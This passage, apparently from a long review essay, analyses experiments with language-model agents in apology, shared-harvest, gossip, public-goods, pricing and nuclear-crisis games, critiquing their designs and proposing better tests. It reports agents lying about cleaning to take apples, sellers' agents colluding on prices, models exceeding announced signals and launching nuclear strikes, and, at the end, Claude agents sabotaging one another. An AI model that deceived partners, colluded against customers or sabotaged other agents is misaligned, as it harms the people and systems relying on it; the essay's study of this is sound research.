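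Many of these theories also assume that the apologiser defected by mistake. Ufeoshi and colleagues' game has no noise, and the prompt states which option each agent chose, so an agent can use an apology to announce a change of plan but not to clear up a misunderstanding. *Moral licensing, instrumental apology and insincerity aversion* describes an experiment in which people reduced their punishment after an apology only if the harm might have been unintentional. When the harm was clearly deliberate, the apology backfired. The victims in Ufeoshi and colleagues' game may have retaliated for a similar reason. Researchers could test this by adding a chance of error to the game.

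### What a longer game between different models would add

One further move is often too little to tell whether an apology worked. In 17 of Mistral's 30 records after a one-sided defection, the payer cooperated while the victim defected. The following round would show whether this was the start of the familiar alternation or *contrite tit-for-tat*, a strategy in which a player that defected by mistake accepts one retaliation without defecting in response, after which both cooperate again.

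A longer game would also show whether repeated apologies lose their effect. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) notes that a reliable record can make even free messages credible, but these agents had no real record, because they had not made the choices that the prompt attributed to them.

Models respond to a partner's record when they have one. In *Trust Between AI Agents*, Chen (2026) had teams of agents play a series of games in which checking a teammate's work cost a coin. Four of the six models cut their checking by roughly 60–85% when a scripted teammate proved reliable. After a failure, they regained trust more slowly than they had formed it, and two failures close together damaged trust more than two far apart. Claude Sonnet 4.6 aimed 57% of its checks at the teammate that had failed when the failures were adjacent, compared with 24% when they were spread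 out. These failures were wrong answers, not defections, but an apology for a second defection may similarly count for less if the two defections were consecutive than if they were far apart.

Pairing different models would separate the effect of the apologiser's behaviour from the effect of the victim's. GPT-5.5's victims forgave about two-thirds of free apologies and Mistral's forgave about a fifth, but each model's victims received apologies only from that same model. If Mistral also retaliated after GPT-5.5's paid apologies, Mistral's failures would be due more to unforgiving victims than to poor apologies. Ufeoshi and colleagues tested four of the 16 possible pairings of four apologisers with four victims.

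Researchers could also assign the payments at random, and in some games take the points from the apologiser without giving them to the victim. Ohtsubo and Watanabe charged people a fee to send an apology, and recipients judged the apology more sincere although they received none of the money. If a model's victims forgave only when they received the points, the payment would be working as repayment and not as a signal of future cooperation.

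## Groups that share a resource or a market

An agent that stops cooperating after another player cheats it hurts only that player in a two-player game, but in a group with a shared resource it also hurts the members who cooperated.

Suppose four players each receive 10 points a round and can put them into a pool. The program multiplies the pool by 1.6 and divides it equally among all four. If three players contribute everything and the fourth contributes nothing, the contributors end the round with 12 points each and the cheat with 22. If one contributor then retaliates by contributing nothing, the cheat drops to 18 points, but the two remaining contributors drop to 8, so each of them loses as much as the cheat does. The retaliator also gains 6 points, so the others can't easily tell retaliation from cheating.

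In a *public goods game*, each player chooses how much to contribute to a pool that benefits the whole group. People who play it repeatedly tend to start out fairly generous and contribute less over time, according to the research that *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) reviews. Contributions hold up better when players can reward others or pay to punish them.

### A liar among honest agents

Tirapongprasert and colleagues' deceptive agents gained little in the prisoner's dilemma because the other player could retaliate. The team also used Gemma 3 12B again to run four agents that shared a supply of apples for 30 rounds. Each round, an agent either harvests apples or cleans up waste. Harvesters split the apples equally and cleaners get nothing. Eight units of waste arrive each round and each cleaner removes four, so two cleaners keep the level steady. The crop shrinks once waste passes 15 units,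 and at 100 units there are no apples.

In some games, each agent could send the whole group one sentence a round. The table shows average apples per round in groups where one agent had different instructions from the other three.

| Group | Lone agent, silent | Lone agent, messages | Each of the others, silent | Each of the others, messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 deceptive, 3 benevolent | 3.76 | 7.13 | 2.14 | 1.38 |
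| 1 deceptive, 3 neutral | 3.92 | 7.87 | 2.03 | 1.21 |
| 1 neutral, 3 benevolent | 4.03 | 1.50 | 1.72 | 2.39 |
| 1 benevolent, 3 neutral | 2.03 | 2.17 | 2.45 | 2.07 |
| 1 benevolent, 3 deceptive | 1.86 | 0.79 | 2.64 | 3.32 |
| 1 neutral, 3 deceptive | 0.85 | 0.90 | 2.51 | 3.45 |

When agents could send messages, a lone deceiver among benevolent agents earned nearly twice as many apples as it did in silence, and each of its companions got about a third fewer. Deceptive agents promised to clean in 43% of the rounds in which they harvested, while the other kinds almost never did. The deceiver's companions cleaned 62–63% of the time in silence (about 1.9 cleaners a round) and 71–78% of the time with messages (2.1 to 2.3 cleaners), so the honest agents were doing all the cleaning that the group needed.

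Tirapongprasert and colleagues attribute this to the shared good, since cleaners can't keep a cheat away from the apples. They also suggest that a public channel leaves no particular agent responsible for calling out a lie. But every agent's prompt listed who had harvested and who had cleaned, so the lies were visible. The honest agents could also have partly defended themselves by harvesting more. If two of them had cleaned each round while the third harvested, the deceiver would have received half of the apples instead of 63%. A stronger model might have limited the damage.

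Messages helped a lone deceiver, but in another group they hurt a lone neutral agent, which was also selfish but never promised to clean while it was harvesting. Without messages, the neutral agent earned 4.03 among benevolent agents, even more than a lone deceiver did. With messages, it earned 1.50, less than its companions.

Messages also lowered the total harvest in the two groups without a deceiver, from 9.19 to 8.67 in one and from 9.38 to 8.38 in the other. The team attributes this to too much cleaning. Harvesters always share the whole crop, so apples go to waste only when all four agents clean at once.

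### Gossip about strangers

A group can punish a cheat without hurting everyone else if its members also deal with one another in pairs. Members don't have to meet the same partner twice, because they can rely on *indirect reciprocity*, in which people help those who have helped others. This requires some way to learn how a stranger has behaved.

*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether gossip is enough to get agents to cooperate. In each round, one of nine agents could give up 1 point so that another agent received 5. The recipient then posted a public message about the donor in one of five tones, from praise to harsh criticism. Each game had 36 rounds, one for each pair of agents, so each agent made only four decisions as a donor.

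Without gossip, a selfish donor has no reason to give, because nobody who could repay it will ever find out. With gossip, a donor that keeps its good name pays 1 point now, receives 5 on its next turn as recipient, pays 1 again, and so on. If *γ* is how much an agent values the next round relative to this one, that sequence is worth:

(5*γ* − 1)/(1 − *γ*²)

If a donor refuses to give and everyone then shuns it, it gets 0. Giving is therefore the better choice whenever *γ* is above one fifth, and the prompt set it at 0.99. If agents know which round is the last, however, they have no incentive to give in any round. Nobody has a reason to give in the last round, so a good reputation brings no benefit in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

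The table shows how often donors gave. Every game stopped after 36 rounds, but the prompt for the first two columns described the game as endless.

| | No gossip | Gossip | Gossip, known end |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 36% | 99% | 96% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% | 2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, chat | 0% | 94% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% | 54% |
| Kimi K2 | 0% | 73% | 0% |
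| Qwen3-235B | 0% | 69% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% | 0% |

Most of these models gave only when a good reputation could benefit them later, as the theory predicts. The prompt encouraged this by describing each agent as rational, far-sighted and interested only in its own payoff. GPT-4o mini gave almost regardless of whether the game had a known end.

High rates of giving don't show that agents would punish a cheat, because agents rarely meet one when nearly everyone gives. Zhu and colleagues therefore added an agent that never gave, and the others gave to it less often as its record of refusals grew. In another test, two agents refused to give to anyone, praised each other and spread false complaints about the rest. With most models, the honest agents still earned more on average than the two conspirators.

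One weak point of the design is that the recipient writes the report. When a donor refuses a cheat, the cheat reports the refusal, and a bare "refused" makes the donor look like a cheat too. A written message can explain why the donor refused. When Zhu and colleagues replaced the messages with a 1 or a 0, cooperation dropped sharply if the agents had no agreed meaning for the digits, and several models did worse even when the agents had agreed on what the digits meant.

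### Contributions that ignore the risk

Agents that always contribute the same amount can look cooperative without responding to what others do. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) looked for this in a game about avoiding a shared disaster. Six players start with 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, they put 0, 2 or 4 units into a pool, then see what everyone gave. If the pool reaches 120 units, they keep whatever they have left. Otherwise, they lose it all with a stated probability.

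An equal share of the target is 20 units, or 2 a round. Players who contribute nothing keep 36 units on average when the risk of disaster is 10%, but only 4 when it is 90%, so contributing 20 to avoid the disaster is worthwhile only at the higher risk.

Five models played 3,950 games. When six copies of the same model played together, four of the five models contributed about 20 units each at every level of risk above zero. In an earlier experiment with people, groups reached the target in half the games at 90% risk and in none at 10%. Even at zero risk, when contributing achieves nothing, only OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna kept its money. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Qwen3-235B gave between 18 and 21 units, and xAI's Grok 4.20 gave 37.

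This is partly due to the prompt, in which the group "must" reach the target and the player has no goal of its own. After the team added that only the player's own payoff mattered, Claude and Gemini gave almost nothing at zero risk but still gave about 20 units when the risk was 10%.

The models did respond to their partners, despite the title of Huynh and colleagues' paper. Each model played with five scripted players who either never contributed or always gave the maximum. In both cases, the history showed after about six rounds that nothing the model did could change the outcome. The units it gave before then are a fair test of reciprocity.

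| | Partners gave nothing | Partners gave the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7.7 | 14.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 13.6 | 10.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 8.5 | 4.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 17.8 | 12.3 |
| Grok 4.20 | 19.6 | 16.7 |

Only Claude gave more to a generous group than to a stingy one. The other four models gave less to the generous group, which could mean they were free-riding on generous partners or making up for stingy ones. Grok's gap is small enough that it could come from slight differences in when the outcome became certain.

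Reciprocity also doesn't help against a defection in the last round. Qwen usually gave 2 units in each of the first nine rounds and nothing in the last. Six copies of Gemini, which gave almost exactly their share, reached the target every time. When Qwen replaced one of them, the group succeeded in only 11 of 30 games. A shortfall of 2 units was enough to put everyone's savings at risk.

The member of a group who contributes the least keeps the most. Huynh and colleagues calculated what would happen if agents copied whichever models earned more. In a population of six, Qwen spread furthest, and groups reached the target 47% of the time at 90% risk, compared with 76% for groups of randomly chosen models. In a population of 30 that mixed freely, Gemini spread furthest at moderate and high risk.

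### Sellers who cooperate at their customers' expense

The apple harvesters and the donors had no customers, so their cooperation harmed nobody outside the group. When sellers cooperate on price, their customers pay more.

Suppose two shops buy an item for $10 and sell it to 100 customers a day, who will pay up to $20 and always choose the cheaper shop. If both charge $20, they split the customers and make $500 each. A shop that cuts its price to $19.99 makes $999 that day, but if its rival then cuts to just above $10, neither makes much from then on. The prospect of retaliation can therefore keep the price at $20, about twice what customers would pay if the shops competed. In this game, undercutting is defection and a price war is the conflict spiral, but customers are better off when the sellers stop cooperating.

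Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports a game of this kind in which three to eight agents paid the same wholesale price and each tried to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, one wrote in round 1 that "a price war just burns everyone's margin," and they had agreed on minimum prices by round 3. Without a direct channel, they used a public listings board to match one another's prices to the penny.

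Anthropic calls both results collusion but did not publish the prices or the number of runs. The missing prices matter in the case of the silent sellers, because competing sellers would also end up with equal prices, close to cost.

*Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) reports price levels for a similar market. The two agents couldn't communicate, and their instructions mentioned long-term profit but not collusion or retaliation. Prices quickly rose well above the competitive level. With one version of the instructions, profits came close to what a monopolist would earn. A 2026 revision of the paper reports the same pattern with GPT-5.2.

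A high price is a shared good for sellers, and some free ride on it. In *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (2026), five GPT-4 agents chose how much to produce instead of what to charge. The larger firms held back output, which kept the price up. The smallest firm produced more than it would have under competition and profited from the higher price.

### Matching a rival or reasoning alike

Copies of one model may set the same price without reacting to each other. Anthropic describes its agents as "low variance", meaning they tend to act alike in similar situations. In a software project, 18 of 30 agents that started at the same time chose the same name, "mvp-game-loop", for their code branch. In another experiment, agents sharing a job queue all flooded it with requests. One run had 2.4 million requests and 117 accepted jobs.

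Anthropic's repeated prisoner's dilemma is the clearest case of agents behaving alike. Although the agents could exchange messages, they all chose the same strategy and defected at the same moment, which sharply reduced their rewards. Retaliation can't explain the first joint defection, because an agent can only retaliate for a move it has already seen. The agents may have reached the same conclusion separately, or reacted to a shared cue such as the approaching end of the game.

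High prices seem to depend more on agents reacting to each other. Fish and colleagues found that after one seller charged a low price, the other charged less for several rounds, though the effect gradually faded. This happened in unscripted play, so something else could have moved both prices. For stronger evidence, they stopped a market partway through, replaced one agent's written reasoning with a passage about avoiding price wars, and let the market continue. That agent then set substantially higher prices. This shows that concern about retaliation keeps prices up, but not that the agents would retaliate. Two copies that were both trying to avoid a price war could keep prices high indefinitely without either having to punish the other.

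*How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) shows that matching a competitor's price can be enough to push prices up. In one run, a language model agent competed with a simple program that raised its price one step after a sale and lowered it one step after a round without one. From round 3, the agent charged the same price as the program. Equal prices split the customers, so the program made a sale every round and kept raising its price until both sellers' prices reached the maximum in round 21. The program doesn't reason like a language model, so the rise can't be due to the two sellers reasoning alike.

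The same kind of agent was slow to punish undercutting. When another program kept its price a step or two lower, the agent kept its own price high for about 200 rounds before lowering it, and the program took 71% of the profit over all 300 rounds.

Bichler and colleagues also varied what two copies of a model could see. Hiding the rival's price, or replacing the full price history with a summary, lowered prices more than any other single change. The copies were equally alike in every version, so the lower prices suggest reciprocity, but each version had only five runs and the results varied widely.

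Two agents don't have to be identical to keep prices high. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that two patient agents based on DeepSeek-R1 charged 22% more than the competitive price. The figure was 21% when one agent ran on a much smaller version of the model, but only 7% when one had poorer access to its rival's past prices. Prices were 36% above the competitive level with three agents, 11% with four and 3% with five. The drop with four and five agents suggests that similarity alone doesn't keep prices high, although it could also happen because identical agents all conclude that a high price won't last among so many sellers.

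Copies might also cooperate because they know they are facing a copy and expect it to choose as they do. *The AI in the Mirror* (Long and Teplica, 2025) falsely told models that their opponent in a public goods game was the same model. All four models gave 2 to 3 points more out of 10 when instructed to maximise their own payoff, but gave less when instructed to put the group first. With reworded prompts that didn't ask for reasoning, the self-interested models' contributions changed by at most 0.6 points in either direction. This expectation can't explain the high prices that Fish and colleagues found, since their agents didn't know the rival was a machine.

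Reading the agents' reasoning may not show whether they are reciprocating or merely reasoning alike, because *Faithful yet Collusive* (2026) finds that stated reasoning doesn't reliably reveal collusion. A better test would be to force one seller to cut its price at a random moment and compare the others' next prices with those in an unaltered copy of the market. The others would follow the cut if they were reciprocating, but not if they merely reasoned alike.

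Regulators could keep sellers' agents from seeing one another's prices. This would remove the information that reciprocity needs, but copies of the same model could still arrive at the same high price separately. Requiring sellers to use different models might prevent that, though Keppo and colleagues' result suggests that the models would have to differ in more than size.

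## Simulated crises between nuclear-armed states

Researchers have also had language models lead imaginary countries in simulations where hostile moves range from sanctions to nuclear strikes. Political scientists call such simulations wargames and run them with people to study crises that are too rare to observe. With models as players, researchers can run more games and read the reasoning each model writes before it moves.

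### Eight countries and an escalation score

Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, had eight copies of a model each lead a country for 14 simulated days. They tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 2.0, Meta's Llama 2 Chat, and GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions and avoid harm. Each day, an agent could choose up to three of 27 actions, from trade agreements to a nuclear attack, and send any number of messages. GPT-3.5 then summarised the consequences for everyone, whichever model was being tested.

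The team gave each kind of action a weight: −2 for de-escalation, 0 for ordinary business, 4 for posturing, 12 for non-violent escalation, 28 for violence and 60 for nuclear weapons. A country's daily escalation score is the sum of the weights of its actions that day, so one nuclear strike counts as much as 15 acts of posturing. The table covers simulations that began without an attack. The last two columns show totals for all eight countries, averaged across simulations.

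| | Average score | Violent actions | Nuclear actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 20.9 | 11.4 | 1.2 |
| GPT-4-Base | 19.1 | 16.3 | 20.4 |
| GPT-4 | 9.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude 2.0 | 4.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Llama 2 Chat | 4.4 | 6.0 | 0.4 |

The score is a poor guide to which model was most dangerous. GPT-4-Base used nuclear weapons 17 times as often as GPT-3.5 but scored lower, because GPT-3.5 took about twice as many actions and got roughly half of its score from posturing. GPT-4 scored twice as high as Llama 2 Chat without ever using violence.

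The score also measures how hostile a country is on a given day, not whether it has become more hostile. GPT-3.5's score rose from 10.2 to 26.0 over the simulation. The other models' scores also rose, but most of those increases were not statistically significant.

Military capacity rose steadily under every model, although countries could choose to disarm. Rivera and colleagues call this an arms-race dynamic, but capacity would also rise if each country built up its forces regardless of what the others did. In at least one case, an agent clearly reacted to a rival. GPT-3.5 cited the rival's new nuclear weapons in its written reasoning before launching a full nuclear attack on it.

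The countries also had reasons to fight from the start. One wanted to regain its historic borders "by all available means", and another refused to recognise the independence of a third.

### Payne's crisis game

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) simulated crises between two countries, Alpha and Beta, and recorded both what each side announced and what it did. The countries loosely resemble the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Alpha has stronger nuclear forces and a cautious young president, while Beta has a larger army and an unpredictable premier. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the two sides. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for 21 games and 329 turns in total.

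On each turn, a model assesses the situation, predicts its rival's next move, declares an intention (its signal) and then chooses an action, which can differ from the signal. Both sides choose at the same time. The actions form a ladder of 30 steps. The models see a description of each step but not its value. These are some of the steps:

| Value | Action |
|---|---|
| −95 | Complete surrender |
| −15 | Stop military activity and propose a ceasefire |
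| 0 | Return all forces to their positions before the crisis |
| 20 | Limited sanctions |
| 80 | Full-scale conventional assault |
| 125 | Announce that nuclear weapons are under consideration |
| 250 | Nuclear test as a demonstration |
| 450 | Tactical nuclear strike on a military target |
| 850 | Threaten major cities and demand surrender |
| 1000 | Strategic nuclear war |

A program compares the two actions and gives territory to the side whose action is higher, in proportion to the difference. A side wins outright if its lead reaches 5 points. Otherwise, the side with more territory when time runs out wins. Threats against cities count as only 350 until one side has used a nuclear weapon.

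Each model sees its rival's last five signals and actions. If a rival's nuclear move went far beyond its signal, the mismatch stays on record for longer, with a weight that falls by about 15% a turn. Payne also added accidents. When a model chooses a step of 125 or above, the program has a 5% to 15% chance of raising the action by one to three steps. Only the side that had the accident knows about it.

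### How high the models climbed

Each model led a country 14 times, counting both sides of its game against itself. The table shows how many of those 14 times it reached each threshold.

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signalling (125) | 14 | 14 | 13 |
| Tactical use (450) | 12 | 11 | 9 |
| Strategic threat (850) | 9 | 4 | 5 |
| Strategic war (1000) | 0 | 1 | 2 |

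In 20 of the 21 games, at least one side reached 450. The exception was GPT-5.2's game against itself, which ran for 40 turns without either side going above 125. Payne says the 20 games involved tactical nuclear use, but moves of 450 and above include two kinds of threat. Three times, a country threatened strategic strikes before anyone had used a nuclear weapon, so slightly fewer than 20 games may have included an actual strike.

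Gemini was the only model to choose strategic nuclear war, on the fourth turn of a scenario with a warning of an imminent enemy strike. GPT-5.2 reached that level twice by accident, after choosing the lower escalation levels 950 and 725.

No model chose any of the eight steps below zero. The mildest move they made was a return to the starting positions, which they chose 45 times, or in about 7% of their moves. Payne suggests that training may make it harder for models to give in than to escalate, or that they treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation. A simpler explanation is that, under the game's rules, a country that makes a concession loses territory to any rival on a higher step, and the game has no ending in which the two sides settle.

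Payne's program awards territory to whichever side escalates further, and this rule also weakens one of his theoretical conclusions. He found that the side more willing to escalate gained the upper hand, and sees this as support for the Cold War strategist Herman Kahn, whose ladder he adapted. But the finding is partly a result of the territory rule.

### Announcements and actions

Payne counted an action as matching its signal if the two were within 50 points of each other.

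| | Matched the signal | Went higher | Stayed lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 71.7% | 17.8% | 10.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50.0% | 24.2% | 25.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 75.3% | 9.9% | 14.8% |

He describes Claude as a cunning deceiver that built trust at low levels and exploited it later. Claude's actions matched its signals 84% of the time when the signals were below 200, but exceeded them 70% of the time when they were between 200 and 500, and 60% of the time when they were above 500.

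The way Payne measured this probably exaggerates the pattern. The steps are much further apart near the top of the ladder, so a model that signals sanctions (20) and then exchanges artillery fire (60) counts as matching its signal, while one that signals a nuclear test (250) and then threatens the rival's forces (350) doesn't. Payne also sorted the turns by the action taken, and high actions are more likely to have exceeded their signals, just as unusually hot days are more likely to have been hotter than forecast.

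The turn rules also limit what a false signal can achieve. Under these rules, a country sees its rival's signal only on the next turn, together with the action that followed. Another passage in the paper, however, describes signals as communication within the turn. If the detailed rules are right, a signal can only shape expectations about later moves, because the rival sees the move it announces at the same time as the signal.

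Payne's main example of GPT-5.2 exploiting its reputation for restraint is the end of a game against Gemini. GPT-5.2 signalled 725 and chose 725, but an accident raised its recorded action to 1000. The attack may still have been unexpected, since Gemini had predicted only conventional war. If the overall figures also include accidents, they overstate how often models chose to exceed their signals.

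### The effect of a deadline

Nine games had only the general limit of 40 turns, and 12 had a deadline between 12 and 20 turns. The win columns leave out games between copies of the same model.

| | Average move, no deadline | Average move, deadline | Wins, no deadline | Wins, deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 187 | 198 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 183 | 180 | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |
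| GPT-5.2 | 78 | 200 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |

Only GPT-5.2's average move differed much between games with and without a deadline. Some of the difference comes from its long, quiet game against itself, which had no deadline. But even against other models, its highest move in each game was at most 450 without a deadline and at least 450 with one.

In a simulated contest over mineral deposits, the side with more territory at the deadline would get all the deposits. GPT-5.2 was behind Claude on the last turn. It wrote that "there is no future turn to recover", launched a tactical nuclear strike and won. Claude had no turn left to retaliate. Such a strike resembles defecting in the last round of a prisoner's dilemma, and it requires no provocation from the other side.

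The games with deadlines also had different stories from those without. In one, the models read that success "requires decisive nuclear action", and in another that "all options must be considered". Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the deadline's effect from that of the rest of the scenario. But he reports that GPT-5.2 tended to de-escalate in earlier rounds of the first-strike scenario, when nobody enforced the deadline, which suggests that time pressure mattered. Playing every scenario both with and without a deadline would show how much it mattered.

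### Matching the rival or climbing regardless

Payne concludes that threats led to escalation more often than to compliance. After a move of 125 or above, the rival stepped down 25% of the time. For moves of 450 or above, the paper gives 18% in one place and 14% (4 of 28) in another. Payne's *Shall we play a game?* (2026), a summary for general readers, gives 25% for the same moves. After explicit conditional threats ("if you do this, we will do that"), rivals stepped down 27% of the time (77 of 285).

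These figures don't include a base rate. If rivals also stepped down after about a quarter of milder moves, the threats made no difference. The other 73% of replies to conditional threats include cases where the rival stayed at the same level as well as cases where it escalated.

A game can escalate because one side keeps matching or exceeding the other's last move, or because one side escalates regardless of what the other does. The games between Claude and GPT-5.2 without a deadline look more like the second case. On turn 13 of an alliance crisis, Claude carried out a tactical nuclear strike while GPT-5.2 was still only announcing that it might use nuclear weapons. Claude kept escalating and reached 575 in that scenario, although GPT-5.2 never went above 250.

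In its written reasoning, Gemini sometimes described its move as a response to its rival's last one. After Claude carried out a nuclear demonstration (250), Gemini argued that anything less than a nuclear threat (350) would show that Claude's brinkmanship was working. But Payne chose such passages as illustrations, so they don't show how often Gemini reasoned this way. A model that is losing territory also has a reason to escalate, regardless of its rival's last move.

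Payne's accidents could provide a much better test, because they raise a country's move at random and its rival can't tell. Researchers could compare the rival's next move after an accident with its next move when the same choice was carried out as intended. If the rival escalates further after accidents, it is responding to the last step, or to the territory that changed hands because of it. If its next move is about the same, it is probably acting independently of that step. The comparison would have to account for each model's estimate of the risk of miscalculation, which sets the chance of an accident.

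Payne doesn't report this comparison, but he has published the game records, which contain 46 turns with an accident across 18 games. That is enough for a first look, although accidents on the last turn of a game have no reply to examine.

No model told its rival that a move had been an accident, although the models were prompted to consider doing so. Their rivals treated the accidents as deliberate. Payne compares this to people's tendency to attribute others' behaviour to character and overlook circumstances, but the rivals had no direct way to know what had happened.

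### A game that ends at the first attack

In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) reduced a crisis to one decision, with each agent choosing in each period to attack or do nothing. Any attack ends the game. An agent does best by attacking while the other waits. Peace is next best, then mutual attack, and the worst outcome is to wait while the other attacks. Games stopped after ten periods, but in most versions the agents didn't know when the game would end.

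The four models were GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, and versions of Anthropic's Sonnet and Google's Gemini. Each model played 20 games against copies of itself in each version of the simulation, so each row below covers 80 games.

| | Ended in war | Began in period 1 | One-sided attacks | Simultaneous attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two agents | 52 (65%) | 51 | 25 | 27 |
| Three agents | 65 (81%) | 59 | 14 | 51 |
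| Two agents, known end | 80 (100%) | 60 | 28 | 52 |
| Two agents, public messages | 34 (42.5%) | 33 | 27 | 7 |

With two agents, 52% of wars began with simultaneous attacks. Adding a third agent raised the share to 78%, and all three attacked at once in 33 of the 65 wars. The share also rose from 52% to 65% when the agents knew when the simulation would end, and it fell to 21% when they could send messages.

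War was more common with three agents partly because an extra player adds another chance that somebody attacks. Pairs of GPT-5 Mini agents went to war in 75% of games. If each agent had attacked independently at the rate this implies, groups of three would have gone to war in 87.5% of games, but they did so in 95%. Across all four models, the same calculation accounts for about 6 of the 16 percentage points by which war increased. Most of the rest comes from Sonnet, which never attacked in pairs but had wars in 6 of its 20 games with three agents.

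Knowing when the game would end had the clearest effect on Sonnet, which went from no wars in 20 games to 20 wars. As in the gossip game, agents could reason back from the last period to the first, and most wars in this version began immediately rather than near the end.

Messages reduced mutual attacks from 27 to 7 but barely changed the number of one-sided attacks, which was 25 without messages and 27 with them. One-sided attacks make up most of the remaining wars only because mutual attacks became rare.

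Chupilkin credits the messages with building trust and reciprocity. But agents could read each other's messages only from the second period on, and the number of wars that began in period 1 was still lower with messages (33) than without (51). Knowing that the other agent would read the message, or writing down a promise of peace, must have changed what agents did in period 1. After that, one war broke out with messages and one without, so the games provide little evidence about the effect of reading messages.

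The game also can't show retaliation, because it ends with the first attack. An attack in the first period isn't a reply to anything, although it may reflect fear of what the other agent is about to do.

The models may have differed partly because they interpreted the payoffs differently. The prompt ranks the outcomes but doesn't specify whether payoffs add up from one period to the next. If they don't, attacking is the better choice whatever the other agent does, and GPT-5 often reasoned this way. Sonnet instead described peace as an "ongoing stream" of good outcomes that an attack would end.

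### Why the games escalate

Jacquelyn Schneider, one of Rivera's co-authors, said that it is "almost like the AI understands escalation, but not de-escalation", according to The Decoder. She added that her team didn't really know why. Rivera and colleagues note that people in similar wargames tend to be more cautious, and suggest that models learned from scholarly literature that covers how conflicts escalate more than how they subside. In War on the Rocks, Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie offered a similar explanation for Payne's results.

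League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, propose instead that the game's objectives cause escalation. They simulated a border crisis between two nuclear-armed countries whose leaders, played by language models, set their own goals. The leaders carried out nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. When League and Dawson gave one country additional tactical nuclear weapons, the two sides again avoided war, this time without demonstrations. In a third version, they told that country to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and both the crisis and the use of nuclear weapons escalated.

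This is evidence that models won't escalate every nuclear crisis they are given. But League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, and they say their results can't establish the cause. Unlike Payne's models, theirs wrote their own moves instead of choosing from a menu, and had no assigned goals in the first two versions. A third of the steps on Payne's menu are nuclear, which may make nuclear moves seem normal.

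The wording of the prompt can also shift behaviour, as it did in the prisoner's dilemma. In *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (Adl and Williams, 2026), eight models played out a dispute over Greenland, with roles that included the United States, Denmark and Greenland. All eight escalated more when the prompt emphasised possible American coercion. In the English-language games, emphasising international law and Greenland's right to self-determination brought escalation back close to its original level. These prompts changed the substance of the dispute as well as its wording, so the results could reflect the scenario as much as the phrasing.

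Payne anticipates the objection that his Cold War setting primed the models. He argues that a recognisable setting lets them draw on relevant knowledge, and that each model played both countries without losing its characteristic style. He also notes that the three models behaved very differently under the same framing. These differences show that the setting didn't fully determine the models' behaviour, but it could still have made all three more aggressive than another setting would have.

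The differences between models are the best evidence that escalation depends partly on a model's disposition. But that disposition may not carry over from one game to another. Claude Sonnet 4 was more aggressive than GPT-5.2 in Payne's games without a deadline, but in Chupilkin's game Sonnet was the most peaceful model and GPT-5 the most warlike. The two sets of games may have used different versions of the models, but the reversal is still a reason not to call either company's models hawkish in general.

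Training after pretraining also affects how much a model escalates. In the simulations by Rivera and colleagues, nuclear strikes made up about 7% of the actions of GPT-4-Base, which lacks this later training, while GPT-4 made none. Escalation in the pretraining text therefore doesn't determine how the finished model will behave. Payne suggests that GPT-5.2's restraint comes from training on people's ratings of its answers, and that a deadline can overcome that restraint. Panda and Reddie attribute nearly the opposite hypothesis to him, that this training produces escalation.

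A model that judges the moves could add to the escalation, for instance by describing an ordinary military exercise as a provocation that the other countries then answer. *Thumb on the scale* (2026) draws on the adjudication practices of traditional wargaming to improve evaluations that AI models judge. In the simulations by Rivera and colleagues, GPT-3.5 wrote the summaries, and it was also the most escalatory of the four fully trained models by the researchers' score. In Payne's game, fixed rules decided the outcome of each turn, so a biased judge can't explain his results.

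The models may also behave differently because they suspect a test. *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026) raises this possibility for judgements about war.

Separating these explanations requires changing one part of a game while keeping the others the same:

| Possible cause | What to change |
|---|---|
| Goals | Run the same crisis with and without an instruction to win |
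| Scoring | Stop giving territory to the higher move, and allow a settlement to end the game |
| Menu | Let models write their own moves in half of the games |
| Wording | Reword the prompt without changing the facts |
| Judge | Give the same moves to several models and to fixed rules |
| Training text | Train copies of one model further on accounts of crises that ended peacefully or in war |
| Disposition | Run several models through every version and see whether their ranking holds |

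The causes may also work together. For example, an instruction to win might lead to nuclear strikes only when the menu offers them. An experiment could test the two differences between League and Dawson's study and Payne's by running four versions of one crisis, with and without assigned goals and with and without a menu. About 25 games of each version would give a good chance of detecting a rise in nuclear use from 20% to 60% between any two.

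Rivera and colleagues suggest pausing a game just before a model escalates and rerunning that turn many times to see whether it consistently makes the same choice. Replacing the rival's last move with a milder one in half of the reruns would also show whether the model was responding to the original move.

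## Coding agents given incompatible tasks on one system

In an experiment from August 2026, Claude models began sabotaging one another while doing an ordinary programming job. Unlike the models in the crisis games, they had not been given a rival or a menu of actions that included attacks. Anthropic published the results in the same report as its pricing game.

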